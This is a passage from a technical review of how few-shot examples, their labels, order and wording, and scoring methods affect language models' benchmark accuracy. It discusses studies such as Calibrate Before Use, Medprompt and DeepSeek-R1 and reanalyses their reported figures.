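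Examples clearly raised the accuracy of three other models (LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B), but LLaMA3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without any. All of these models were instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning alone can't explain the difference. Size can't either, since LLaMA2-7B is more than four times as large as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Cheng and colleagues suspect that developers trained the newer models on so many worked solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing.

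The standard examples might have been too easy for these models. To check, the researchers replaced the worked answers with ones written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. They used at most four from DeepSeek-R1 because its answers were long. The new examples generally worked better than the standard eight, and with six from Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen2.5-72B scored slightly higher on MATH than it did zero-shot. In most settings, however, the zero-shot prompt still worked as well or better.

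Scrambling the worked answers also did little harm to scores, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers left the example questions intact, so the prompt still contained real maths problems. The unscrambled examples had not raised these models' scores, so there was no gain for scrambling to remove. The same test would be more informative on LLaMA2-7B, which did gain from the examples. If it kept that gain with scrambled answers, the mathematics in the examples could not have caused it.

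### What attention maps can show

Cheng and colleagues also looked inside Qwen2.5-7B for signs that it ignores examples. At each position, an attention head gives every token up to that point a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The head's output is

o = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the information that the head takes from token i. The researchers mapped the weights of one head in the last layer for one GSM8K question, and added maps averaged over all the heads in each layer. While the model wrote its answer, the tokens in the examples had low weights, and the instruction and test question had higher ones. They conclude that the model largely ignores the examples.

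Attention maps that show a small weight on each example token don't establish that the examples have little effect, because many small weights can add up. Suppose 1,000 example tokens have a weight of 0.0003 each and 50 question tokens have a weight of 0.01 each. Each question token has about 33 times the weight of an example token, but the examples still receive 30% of the attention and the question 50%. The weights also leave out the value vectors vᵢ, so a token with a small weight can contribute a lot if its value vector is large.

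Information from the examples can also reach the answer indirectly, through the test question. The model processes the question after the examples, so the question's tokens may already carry that information when the model starts to answer. Averaging over attention heads can also hide the few that matter, like the 3% that Llama 3 8B relied on to recognize the task.

Qwen2.5-7B's answers are also evidence against the claim that it ignores examples. Like Llama 3.1 8B, it got partly different questions wrong with examples than without, so the examples affected its answers even if they did not improve its score. A better test would block attention to the examples while the model processes and answers the test question, and count how many answers change.

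### Practice with the benchmark's type of question

A model may not need examples on a benchmark because its developers trained it on similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For instance, developers may add instructions and multiple-choice questions to a base model's training text, or choose training data that raises benchmark scores. This differs from cheating, in which the test questions themselves end up in the training data.

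One study compared 56 base models trained before and after November 2023. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Every model was then trained further on the same data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, mostly because the older models improved so much.

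The newer models' advantage on MMLU also depended on the question format. They were well ahead with lettered options, but the gap was less than a point with cloze scoring. Old and new models were about level on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze scoring. When the researchers rewrote those questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. The newer models had mainly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more.

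Training on similar questions may explain why few-shot examples sometimes fail to raise a model's score. If examples mainly show a model how a type of question works, a model that has already trained on thousands of similar questions has little left to learn from five more. This explanation is an inference, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared older models with newer ones, not zero-shot prompts with few-shot ones.

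Their results also show that examples are a poor substitute for additional training. Every model had five examples in its prompt on both MMLU and GSM8K, but many older models did no better than guessing until they had the additional training. Researchers could test directly whether this training makes examples redundant by measuring how much examples improve the older models' scores before and after it. If it does, the gain should shrink.

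This explanation fits the results for GPT-OSS 20B, which gained more from examples on altered maths problems than on the original ones. But the altered problems were also harder, which left more errors to correct. Training on the test task may also explain why some base models need no examples. Qwen 1.5's base training included instruction data. If Qwen3's did too, that could help explain why the base version of Qwen3-14B solved GSM8K problems without examples.

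If few-shot examples don't improve a model's score on a well-known benchmark, that is weak evidence that they won't help on other tasks. A company's own forms or categories, for example, are unlikely to resemble anything the model was trained on.

### From Medprompt to o1-preview

Two studies of medical exam questions, published a year apart, trace the change from instruction-tuned to reasoning models. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) introduced Medprompt, which combines examples with other techniques. For each test question, the researchers

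1. found the five most similar questions in a training set;
2. put them into the prompt with reasoning that GPT-4 had written, leaving out any question that GPT-4 had answered wrongly;
3. asked GPT-4 for an answer five times, shuffling the options each time, and took the most common answer.

In 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, tested it on the same benchmarks. These are results for MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam:

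| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | No examples | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4 | Five examples | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Medprompt | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | No examples | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | Examples | about 88% | about 12% |
| o1-preview | No examples | 96.0% | 4.0% |

Medprompt cut the error rate by 47% compared with the ordinary five-example prompt, but examples account for only part of this. Medprompt used a newer version of GPT-4, which may have been better to begin with. When the researchers added the techniques one at a time, examples contributed 2.2 points, written reasoning 3.4 and voting 2.2, though these figures depend on the order used.

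Voting over several answers can raise accuracy even without few-shot examples. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right about 94% of the time. If it gets a question right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to about 32% when all its wrong answers agree. Comparing one zero-shot answer with a vote over five few-shot answers would therefore attribute the effect of voting to the examples.

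The effect of reasoning is harder to separate from the effect of examples, because the examples included reasoning and GPT-4 then wrote its own in the same manner. The content of the reasoning in the examples seems to have mattered. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 83.8% when medical experts wrote that reasoning and 86.9% when GPT-4 wrote it. By contrast, scrambling the solutions in Qwen2.5's examples made little difference to its scores.

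Five examples lowered o1-preview's accuracy on MedQA. Nori and colleagues ran each prompt three times because the model's answers vary at random, and they describe the drop as significant. On the other benchmarks, examples mostly made no difference or lowered the score. Examples and voting had each added 2.2 points for GPT-4. With o1-preview, voting still improved the score on every benchmark, and a more detailed task description helped slightly.

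MedQA contains some faulty questions, and o1-preview may have been close to the highest possible score. Being near that limit could hide a gain from few-shot examples, but it could not cause a lower score.

Nori and colleagues suspect that several similar examples confused o1-preview. The examples may also have encouraged it to reason less. The researchers' template ends with "Answer: (", so the examples probably showed only the letter of each answer, whereas Medprompt's examples included reasoning. In a separate experiment, o1-preview's accuracy tended to rise when prompts made it reason for longer. Comparing the number of reasoning tokens it used with and without examples would test this explanation.

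### DeepSeek-R1 and advice against examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on one of the first open reasoning models, states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance. It recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format, without examples.

They give no figures with this statement. In the appendix on their test prompts, they write more cautiously that worked examples "may hurt" the model. For that reason, they removed the examples from the standard prompts for MMLU-Pro, C-Eval and CLUEWSC. Their main results include only one score for each of these benchmarks, so readers cannot see how much the change helped. They kept three examples for DROP, a reading test on which the model's F1 of 92.2 was the highest among the models they compared.

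Later tests by other researchers contradict the claim that few-shot examples "consistently" degrade DeepSeek-R1's performance. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30.

On some reasoning problems, examples lowered scores. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning about absurd versions of real situations. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly without examples, but its accuracy fell to between 0.88 and 0.98 with them, depending on the rules of the imagined world. Some other models lost more, and the losses were not limited to reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 0.89 to 0.67 on one set of rules. Qwen2.5-72B stayed at 0.97 or above on every set.

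DeepSeek-R1 could solve the absurd problems perfectly by reasoning, so examples could only distract it. But thirty labelled reviews can show a model exactly where the line falls between positive and very positive reviews in a dataset, which it can't work out by reasoning alone.

OpenAI's advice was milder than DeepSeek's. According to Nori and colleagues, OpenAI warned in its 2024 guide to reasoning models that examples or retrieved text might not help and could make answers worse. It also advised against telling these models to think step by step, since they already do. All this advice concerned the first reasoning models and may not apply to later ones.

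### Tests from 2026

Newer models also gain from examples, but often only a few points. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared zero-shot and four-shot prompts for text classification. GPT-5.2's scores typically rose by 1% to 3% with examples, while the smaller Qwen3-8B's scores often rose by more than 10%.

These percentages understate how much the stronger model responded to examples. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's macro-F1 on SST-2, the film review dataset, rose from 95.31 to 96.22, which is less than a point but almost a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. Qwen3-8B still gained more on AG News. Four examples closed more than a third of its gap when it answered directly, compared with a tenth for GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

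The results for Qwen3-8B also suggest that reasoning and examples partly substitute for each other. On AG News, examples added 7.75 points when the model answered directly but only 1.07 when it reasoned first. Reasoning without examples had already raised its score by about 6 points, so there was less left to gain.

A similar pattern may explain the results of *TransMode-LLM* (2026), in which models predicted how people would travel. The paper compared each model's zero-shot score with its best score from 1 to 10 examples. Choosing the best score favours examples, yet some models still did not gain. The paper suggests that strong reasoning models may already have enough knowledge of the task, and that too many examples may restrict their reasoning.

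Examples that show only answers can especially hurt performance on tasks that need reasoning. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, three examples without working lowered scores on maths and science problems but raised most models' scores on question answering and summaries. The researchers suspect that the bare answers discouraged models from writing out their reasoning on the maths and science problems, and that the examples helped on the other tasks by showing the expected output format. Adding working to the same examples could test the first explanation.

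Examples can also greatly lower the scores of a large, recent model. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), Qwen 3 235B scored 26 points lower with examples when it classified the outcomes of court cases. Examples lowered only 12 of the 21 scores measured, though the researchers call the losses systematic.

### Where examples still help

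Examples remain useful when a task depends on something the model could not have learned in training and the instructions do not explain. A company might file a complaint about a late refund under "billing" if the customer has already paid and under "service" otherwise. A model cannot deduce this from the category names. If the company writes the rule down, a capable model may need no examples. But many such conventions exist only in past decisions, and labelled examples are then the easiest way to convey them.

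Even a written rule may not be enough if it gives familiar labels new meanings. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of political categories, Mistral-7B mostly kept using the old meanings until they relabelled the examples too. Newer models may follow such definitions better. Still, GPT-5.2's larger gains in *TextReasoningBench* came on subjective tasks, where annotators make judgements that are hard to put into a definition. Sarcasm detection, for example, improved by 3.89%.

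Examples can also help when the output format is unusual. GPT-5.4, despite being a frontier model, wrote far more usable tool calls on BFCL after seeing three examples. A precise description of the format might have worked just as well, so an evaluator should try that before concluding that the model needs examples.

Examples can also help when a model has to answer without reasoning first, for instance to save time or money. GPT-6.1-Terra was answering this way when examples raised its score on the artificial graph task. To find out whether it needs the examples or only time to reason, an evaluator would have to rerun the prompts with and without examples and let it reason at length.

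## How examples add errors

Few-shot examples can add errors even when every example is correct, because a model can imitate incidental features of the prompt. These include which labels appear most often, which label comes last, and the prompt's wording and length.

### Labels that appear often or last

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied how examples add errors in GPT-2 and GPT-3. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model four labelled film reviews from SST-2, varying the number of positive reviews and their order. The test set had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, but the model was strongly biased towards whichever label was more common in the examples.

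The model also favored the label of the last example. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, so the last label outweighed the majority.

GPT-3's average accuracy on DBPedia, which has 14 topics, fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues traced such drops to the model repeating the example's label. GPT-3 also repeated example answers when it completed factual statements. After four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, though only 24.7% should have.

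Newer models differ in how strongly a single example's label affects them. Dikaios and colleagues gave each of five models one example, varied its label, and measured the smallest share of predictions that would have to change for the label totals to match the true ones. On MNLI, an example labelled "neutral" raised this share from 0.260 to 0.607 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 0.014 to 0.122 for Gemma 2 9B. The example's label did not significantly affect Mistral 7B's scores on any dataset. Phi-4-mini was affected most on MNLI, where one example made it give almost every question the same label.

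For most of the models, an example labelled "entailment" worked best. Dikaios and colleagues suspect that such examples are more informative. But if a model chooses "entailment" too rarely without examples, seeing that label could also help by offsetting that bias.

### Correcting the bias with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues found that these biases often shift all of a model's answers in the same direction without making it worse at telling the inputs apart. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive. Raising the probability required to call a review positive from 50% to 68% would have made its accuracy 94%.

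Their correction estimates the shift without any labelled test data. It keeps the examples in the prompt but replaces the test question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Any preference for a label must then come from the prompt or from the model's own habits. For each label y, the corrected score is

score(y) = p(y | examples, question) / p(y | examples, "N/A")

With one negative example followed by one positive one, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose it then gives a real review a 58% probability:

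| | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for the review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Review divided by "N/A" | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The corrected answer is "negative", because the model assigned "positive" a lower probability for the review than for an empty input. With two labels, the correction moves the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

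Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities over three empty inputs, and the correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. But it requires label probabilities, which many commercial models do not supply, and assumes that the empty input is neutral. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that the bias estimate can be inaccurate for tasks with several sentences per question. Later methods replace empty inputs such as "N/A" with random words from the task's texts or estimate the bias from a batch of real questions.

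### The order of the examples

Four examples can come in 24 different orders. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. On SST-2, the same model with the same four examples could score above 85% in one order and about 50%, no better than guessing, in another.

Larger models' accuracy varied less, but only on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3 model, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 on Subj, where the task is to classify sentences as subjective or objective. Adding more examples raised the GPT-2 models' average scores but did not reliably reduce the variation.

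A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. With the same order, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 88.7% and the 0.8-billion-parameter version scored 51.6%. The rankings of all 24 orders for the 2.7-billion- and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. An evaluator who uses the same order for every model may therefore favour some of them by chance.

A preference for the last label can't be the whole explanation. If every model shared it equally, the same sequences of labels should work well for all of them. Lu and colleagues compared the six possible sequences of two positive and two negative examples and found no such agreement across models, though six sequences are too few for a precise comparison.

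In most of the failing prompts, the model gave one label far too often. Lu and colleagues used this to choose better orders without an answer key. They had the model write its own unlabelled test sentences, classified these with each order, and calculated the entropy of the predicted labels:

H = −Σ pᵧ log pᵧ

Here pᵧ is the share of sentences that receive label y. With natural logarithms and two labels, the entropy H is 0.69 for an even split and 0.33 for a 90–10 split. Keeping the orders with the highest entropy raised the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2's average on SST-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%. The orders that worked best averaged 86.1%, so avoiding lopsided predictions achieved most of the possible improvement. This method could select the wrong orders on a task where one label is rare.

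Lu and colleagues also tried Zhao's correction. It raised accuracy considerably, but the scores still varied a lot between prompts. A likely reason is that the correction multiplies each label's probability by a factor that stays the same for every question, so it can undo a general preference for a label but can't restore a distinction the model no longer makes between two questions. *Order Matters* (2025), which measured the effects of example order and example choice separately, also reports that universally good orders are hard to find.

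### Unrelated subjects and repeated letters on MMLU

Five examples from the same subject normally precede each MMLU question. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) used examples from other subjects instead, and accuracy fell by about 2 points for most of the 11 models.

Models lost most of the gain from examples when the examples were unrelated. Mistral-7B scored 59.6% with no examples, 62.4% with the usual ones and 59.6% with unrelated ones. Its instruction-tuned version did worse with unrelated examples (51.7%) than with none (53.5%). In the figures from Alzahrani and colleagues, Llama-2-7b was the only base model to end up halfway between its zero-shot and five-shot scores. The other six kept about a third of their gain or less, though Alzahrani and colleagues write that base models ended up halfway.

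In another test, they rearranged the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always the same letter. They report that this lowered accuracy by 11 to 28 points in every case, but the comparison is faulty. They ran the test on only three hard subjects (college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts) and subtracted the models' scores on all 57. Their appendix contains the right baseline, the five-shot scores on those three subjects. These are the accuracies in percent for four of the models:

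| Model | Usual examples | All A | All B | All C | All D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b | 33.3 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.0 | 34.7 | 41.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 |
| Llama-2-70b | 44.7 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Yi-34B | 49.3 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 48.7 |

Yi-34B's reported loss of 26 to 28 points shrinks to a change of at most one point. Averaged over all 11 models, accuracy fell by 3.2 points when every example answer was A, and by less than 1 point when every answer was one of the other letters. With only 300 questions, most of the changes for individual models could be due to chance.

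Llama-2-7b's drop with A is too large for that. A was the correct answer to 59 of the 300 original questions, so a model that always chose A would score about 20%, close to Llama-2-7b's 22%. In another test, the researchers also made A the correct answer to every test question, so a model's accuracy was the share of questions for which it chose A. Llama-2-7b chose A 79% of the time, while its chat version, given the same kind of examples, chose it 17% of the time. Part of this difference existed without the examples, because Llama-2-7b already favoured A.

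Accuracy is a poor measure of this bias. A model that chooses D too often gains on questions where D is correct and loses on the others, so its score may hardly change. Counting how often the model chooses each letter would reveal the bias directly.

### Correct examples with misleading wording

The film review test in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* also shows how models pick up the wording of examples. Each prompt contains 32 examples. The percentages in the results, from 0% to 100%, are the share of those examples that the researchers rewrote with negations but still labelled correctly.

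They tested each model on the original sentences and on sentences rewritten in the same way. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over 100 random selections:

| Model | Test sentences | No examples | 0% rewritten | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Rewritten | 79.1 | 37.3 | 85.2 | 90.5 | 95.4 | 99.2 |
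| Llama-2-7B | Original | 96.4 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Rewritten | 93.6 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 56.8 | 71.0 | 88.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Original | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Rewritten | 97.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Original | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Rewritten | 58.2 | 39.2 | 24.6 | 26.0 | 23.8 | 15.8 |

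Adding 32 ordinary examples tripled Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the rewritten sentences, from 20.9% to 62.7%. Rewriting all the examples too reduced it to 0.8%. The model made almost no errors on the original sentences with any prompt. The contrast between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B described earlier also comes from the rewritten sentences. Ordinary examples slightly helped both models on the original ones.

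Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.3%, which is worse than guessing, so it must have been misreading many of the sentences in a consistent way. Ordinary examples fit the simple rule that a sentence containing "wonderful" is positive, but that rule gives the wrong answer for "I can't say that this film is wonderful". If the model followed this rule, a few negated examples would be enough to show that it fails, and rewriting a quarter of the examples with negation did raise the score to 85.2%.

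This explanation doesn't fit Qwen3.5-2B, which did worse on negated sentences the more negated examples its prompt contained. None of the changes had much effect on Gemma-4-31B. The same 32 examples can therefore improve one model's handling of negation, worsen another's and barely change a third's.

Parse failures can't explain these results, because the researchers allowed the models to generate only one of the two labels. A lack of useful examples doesn't fully explain the losses either. Llama-2-7B scored 85.6% on the original sentences when the researchers replaced all 32 example sentences with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", but only 56.9% when they negated all 32 instead. When only a small percentage of the examples were rewritten, scores also fell less if the rewritten examples looked less like the ordinary ones. However, the test probably has only 110 sentences,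 since all the zero-shot scores are multiples of 1/110, and these sentences are more formulaic than real reviews.

The position of the rewritten examples mattered too, but not in the same way for every model. When the last 16 of the 32 examples were rewritten, Llama-2-7B scored 92.3% on the original sentences, compared with 95.2% when the first 16 were rewritten. The paper concludes that small models are especially sensitive to the end of the prompt. But Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B scored lower when the first 16 were rewritten. Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.5% in that case and 98.4% when the last 16 were rewritten.

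Irrelevant details in worked examples can also cause errors. In a test on the harder of two sets of maths word problems, the researchers added unnecessary numbers to all 16 example problems without changing the solutions. Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while Llama-2-13B's stayed at about 56%.

### Short solutions

A model can also copy the length of the examples. If each example solves a problem in two lines, the model is likely to write a two-line solution too, even if the new problem needs ten. Suppose a model gets 95% of problems right when it works them out fully and 80% when it answers briefly. If examples raise the share of brief answers from 10% to 70%, its accuracy falls from 93.5% to 84.5%, even though its underlying ability hasn't changed.

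The evidence for this effect is mostly indirect. The effect could explain why o1-preview did worse on medical questions after examples that probably showed only the answer letter, and *DeepSEA* suggests a similar reason for lower scores on maths and science problems.

*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* tests models with logic examples that contain short, fixed chains of reasoning. On the hardest problems, eight ordinary examples raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 58.3% to 75.0% but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 73.3% to 71.5% and Gemma-4-31B's from 87.3% to 85.9%. The two stronger models may have replaced their own better reasoning with the shorter reasoning in the examples. But these losses are small enough to be due to chance, and the paper does not compare answer lengths.

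### Too many examples

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) report in *The Few-shot Dilemma* that some models' scores rise with the first examples and then fall as more are added, which they call over-prompting. They tested seven models or model families, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, on classifying software requirements as functional (what a program should do) or non-functional (such as how fast or secure it should be). They chose examples at random or by similarity to the test question. Even relevant examples lowered some models' scores when there were too many.

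If examples both help and harm performance, we would expect scores to peak and then fall as more examples are added. The first few show the model what the task is and how to answer, so later ones add little. But each new example can still change the balance of labels, put a different label last or reinforce an accidental pattern in the wording.

A peak in a single curve is weak evidence, though, because every such curve has a highest point. Schoch and Ji found that scores for one set of examples in one order keep fluctuating. Averages over many sets are more convincing. In the inference study by Dikaios and colleagues, which averaged over ten sets, Llama 3.1 8B did best on QNLI with a single "entailment" example, and its score only declined as more examples were added. On MNLI, by contrast, Phi-4-mini's score recovered only with many examples.

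The same Llama model's score on AG News also fell sharply with eight examples. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the longer prompt overwhelmed the model's capacity, but this is unlikely because eight short news articles fill only a tiny part of Llama 3.1 8B's 128,000-token context window.

### The dip on AG News

Llama 3.3 70B's F1 on AG News fell from 0.907 with no examples to 0.635 with two, then recovered to about 0.78 with five and eight. Dwivedi and Soni propose that the model already had a strong prior for the task, which the examples disrupted. In their account, one or two examples lead the model to reason about them and write longer replies, which makes its classifications worse. More examples repeat the short format often enough that the model partly returns to it.

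They offer no direct evidence for this, such as reply lengths. Their limit of 20 tokens also left little room for reasoning. Longer replies could still have lowered the score, because the corrected extraction program accepts the first category name it finds. If a reply began "This article about the World Cup belongs to Sports", the program would record "World".

A rival explanation is that the prompts with one, two or three examples did not show all four labels. If the model avoids labels it has not seen, it will put some articles from the missing categories into the ones it has seen. Liu's experiments with dogs and cats showed that small base models can avoid unseen labels almost completely. Five examples can cover all four categories, and the score had partly recovered at five.

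Llama 3.3 70B must sometimes have predicted labels that were missing from the examples. A category that the model never predicts has an F1 of 0, so if it had predicted only the labels in the examples, its macro-F1 could not have exceeded 0.25 with one label or 0.5 with two. The actual scores were 0.757 and 0.635.

A partial bias is possible. Suppose a model sorts articles into four equal-sized categories perfectly, except that it moves half of the articles in the categories missing from its examples into the ones shown, spread evenly. Its macro-F1 would be 0.64 with one label shown, 0.73 with two and 0.86 with three. An effect of this size could produce much of the dip, but the score should then be lowest with one example, and the actual low came with two. The particular examples would have to account for that difference.

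Other facts count against the rival explanation. The instruction always listed all four categories. Eight examples were enough to show each category twice, yet the score was still far below its zero-shot level. The order of the examples might explain that low score. Dwivedi and Soni always sorted them by category, so a prompt with two examples per category ended with two of the same label, which could have biased the model towards that label. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini had no comparable dip with the same examples, so either explanation requires Llama 3.3 70B to be unusually easily misled.

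The published results aren't enough to answer the question, because Dwivedi and Soni give F1 by category only as an average over all six example counts. For Llama 3.3 70B, these averages range from 0.717 for Business to 0.783 for Sports. If one category had been missing from all three of the smallest prompts, its average would probably differ more from the others, but the missing categories may have changed from prompt to prompt.

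A table of true and predicted categories for each number of examples would be much more informative. If missing labels caused the dip, most of the additional errors would be articles from missing categories that the model assigned to the categories shown. If the order caused it, the model would choose the last example's category too often. If examples disrupted the model's prior in general, the errors might not be related to the labels shown.

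A new experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could give the model a single example and vary its label across the four categories, to see whether the errors change with it. They could also use sets of four examples, one per category, in many random orders. Dwivedi and Soni tested three and five examples but not four, the smallest number that can show every label. If the score with these sets returned to about 0.9, missing labels or the order would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 0.7 whichever label came last, that would favour Dwivedi and Soni's explanation, provided the full replies showed that the extraction program had not caused the errors.

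## Why some models are more sensitive to wording than others

A model can gain nothing from examples and still be sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The model averaged 75.7% without examples and 75.0% with them, but typos in the questions lowered its score by about nine points in both cases.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) introduced FormatSpread, a method that samples plausible layouts for a prompt and reports the range of scores. Switching between layouts with the same meaning changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. The sensitivity persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning, and a layout that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. Newer models vary less, but researchers disagree about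 how much of the remaining variation comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

### Small margins flip easily

A model changes its answer when a rival answer overtakes the one it preferred. How easily this happens depends on the margin between them:

m = log p(best answer) − log p(second-best answer)

The best answer is about 2.7 times as probable as its rival when the margin is 1, and about 20 times as probable when the margin is 3. Suppose a change of prompt shifts the margin by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer with a margin of 1 then flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 3 flips about 0.1% of the time.

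Two models with the same score can differ greatly in their sensitivity to wording. If a new wording shifts margins with a standard deviation of 1, it changes about 16% of answers from a model whose margins are all 1, and almost none from a model whose margins are all 3. The same change of wording may also shift one model's margins further than another's. If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, an answer with a margin of 3 flips 7% of the time.

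*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) shows that a disturbance flips a model's top answer exactly when it raises another answer's score, relative to the top answer's, by more than the original gap between them. The paper tested this by running the same model at a different numerical precision, with the prompt unchanged. The change in precision typically moved a token's score by only about 0.026, so only near-ties flipped.

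Changes in wording can shift margins much further. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that reads medical images. The model favoured "yes" by a margin of 8.75 when asked "Is there pleural effusion?", but favoured "no" by 0.625 when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image. This shift of about 9.4 would essentially never happen if shifts had a standard deviation of 1, so a large margin does not guarantee a stable answer.

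The shifts are also not purely random. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about pictures, with and without an unrelated passage of text in the prompt. They measured the margin of "yes" over "no", which is negative when the model prefers "no". For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about whether an object is in the picture, the new margin was close to

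0.55 × old margin − 1.05

The passage shrank the model's preferences and pushed them towards "no". This shift should turn any "yes" with a margin below 1.9 into a "no", while a "no" stays a "no". For example, a "yes" with a margin of 1.5 should become a "no" with a margin of about 0.2. Only 2.3% of the answers changed, presumably because few margins were that small. In all the models tested, answers with small margins flipped most often.

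The size of the shift depended on the model and on how the prompt introduced the passage. On another benchmark, the unrelated text changed 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, but 42.0% when the prompt described the same text as possibly related to the image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that description raised the share of changed answers only from 9.0% to 9.8%.

### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Flips caused by wording can cancel out, just like those caused by examples. If a model gets half of a two-option test right and a new wording flips 16% of its answers at random, it loses about 8 correct answers per 100 questions and gains about 8, so its score stays the same. A model that gets 90% right has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix, so the same flip rate lowers its score by about 13 points.

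*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that paraphrasing questions can change more answers than the change in accuracy shows. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 73.7% and GPT-4o's from 56.6% to 55.8%. In a harder test, GPT-3.5 got 9.1% of the original questions right. Paraphrasing made 41.5% of those correct answers wrong and corrected 1.6% of the wrong ones, so accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. GPT-3.5 answered 2.1% of the questions correctly in every wording.

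### Variation that comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording is an artifact of rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates per benchmark that GPT-4o wrote by paraphrasing the original prompts. They scored the replies with conventional methods and then with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the two matched.

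On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 and the average accuracy was 0.90. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between the rankings from two templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

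The two methods also scored different outputs. On ARC-Challenge, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options, whereas the judge read an answer the model wrote out. An accuracy of 0.25 is what guessing yields with four options, so under some templates the option probabilities probably contained almost no information about what the model would have answered.

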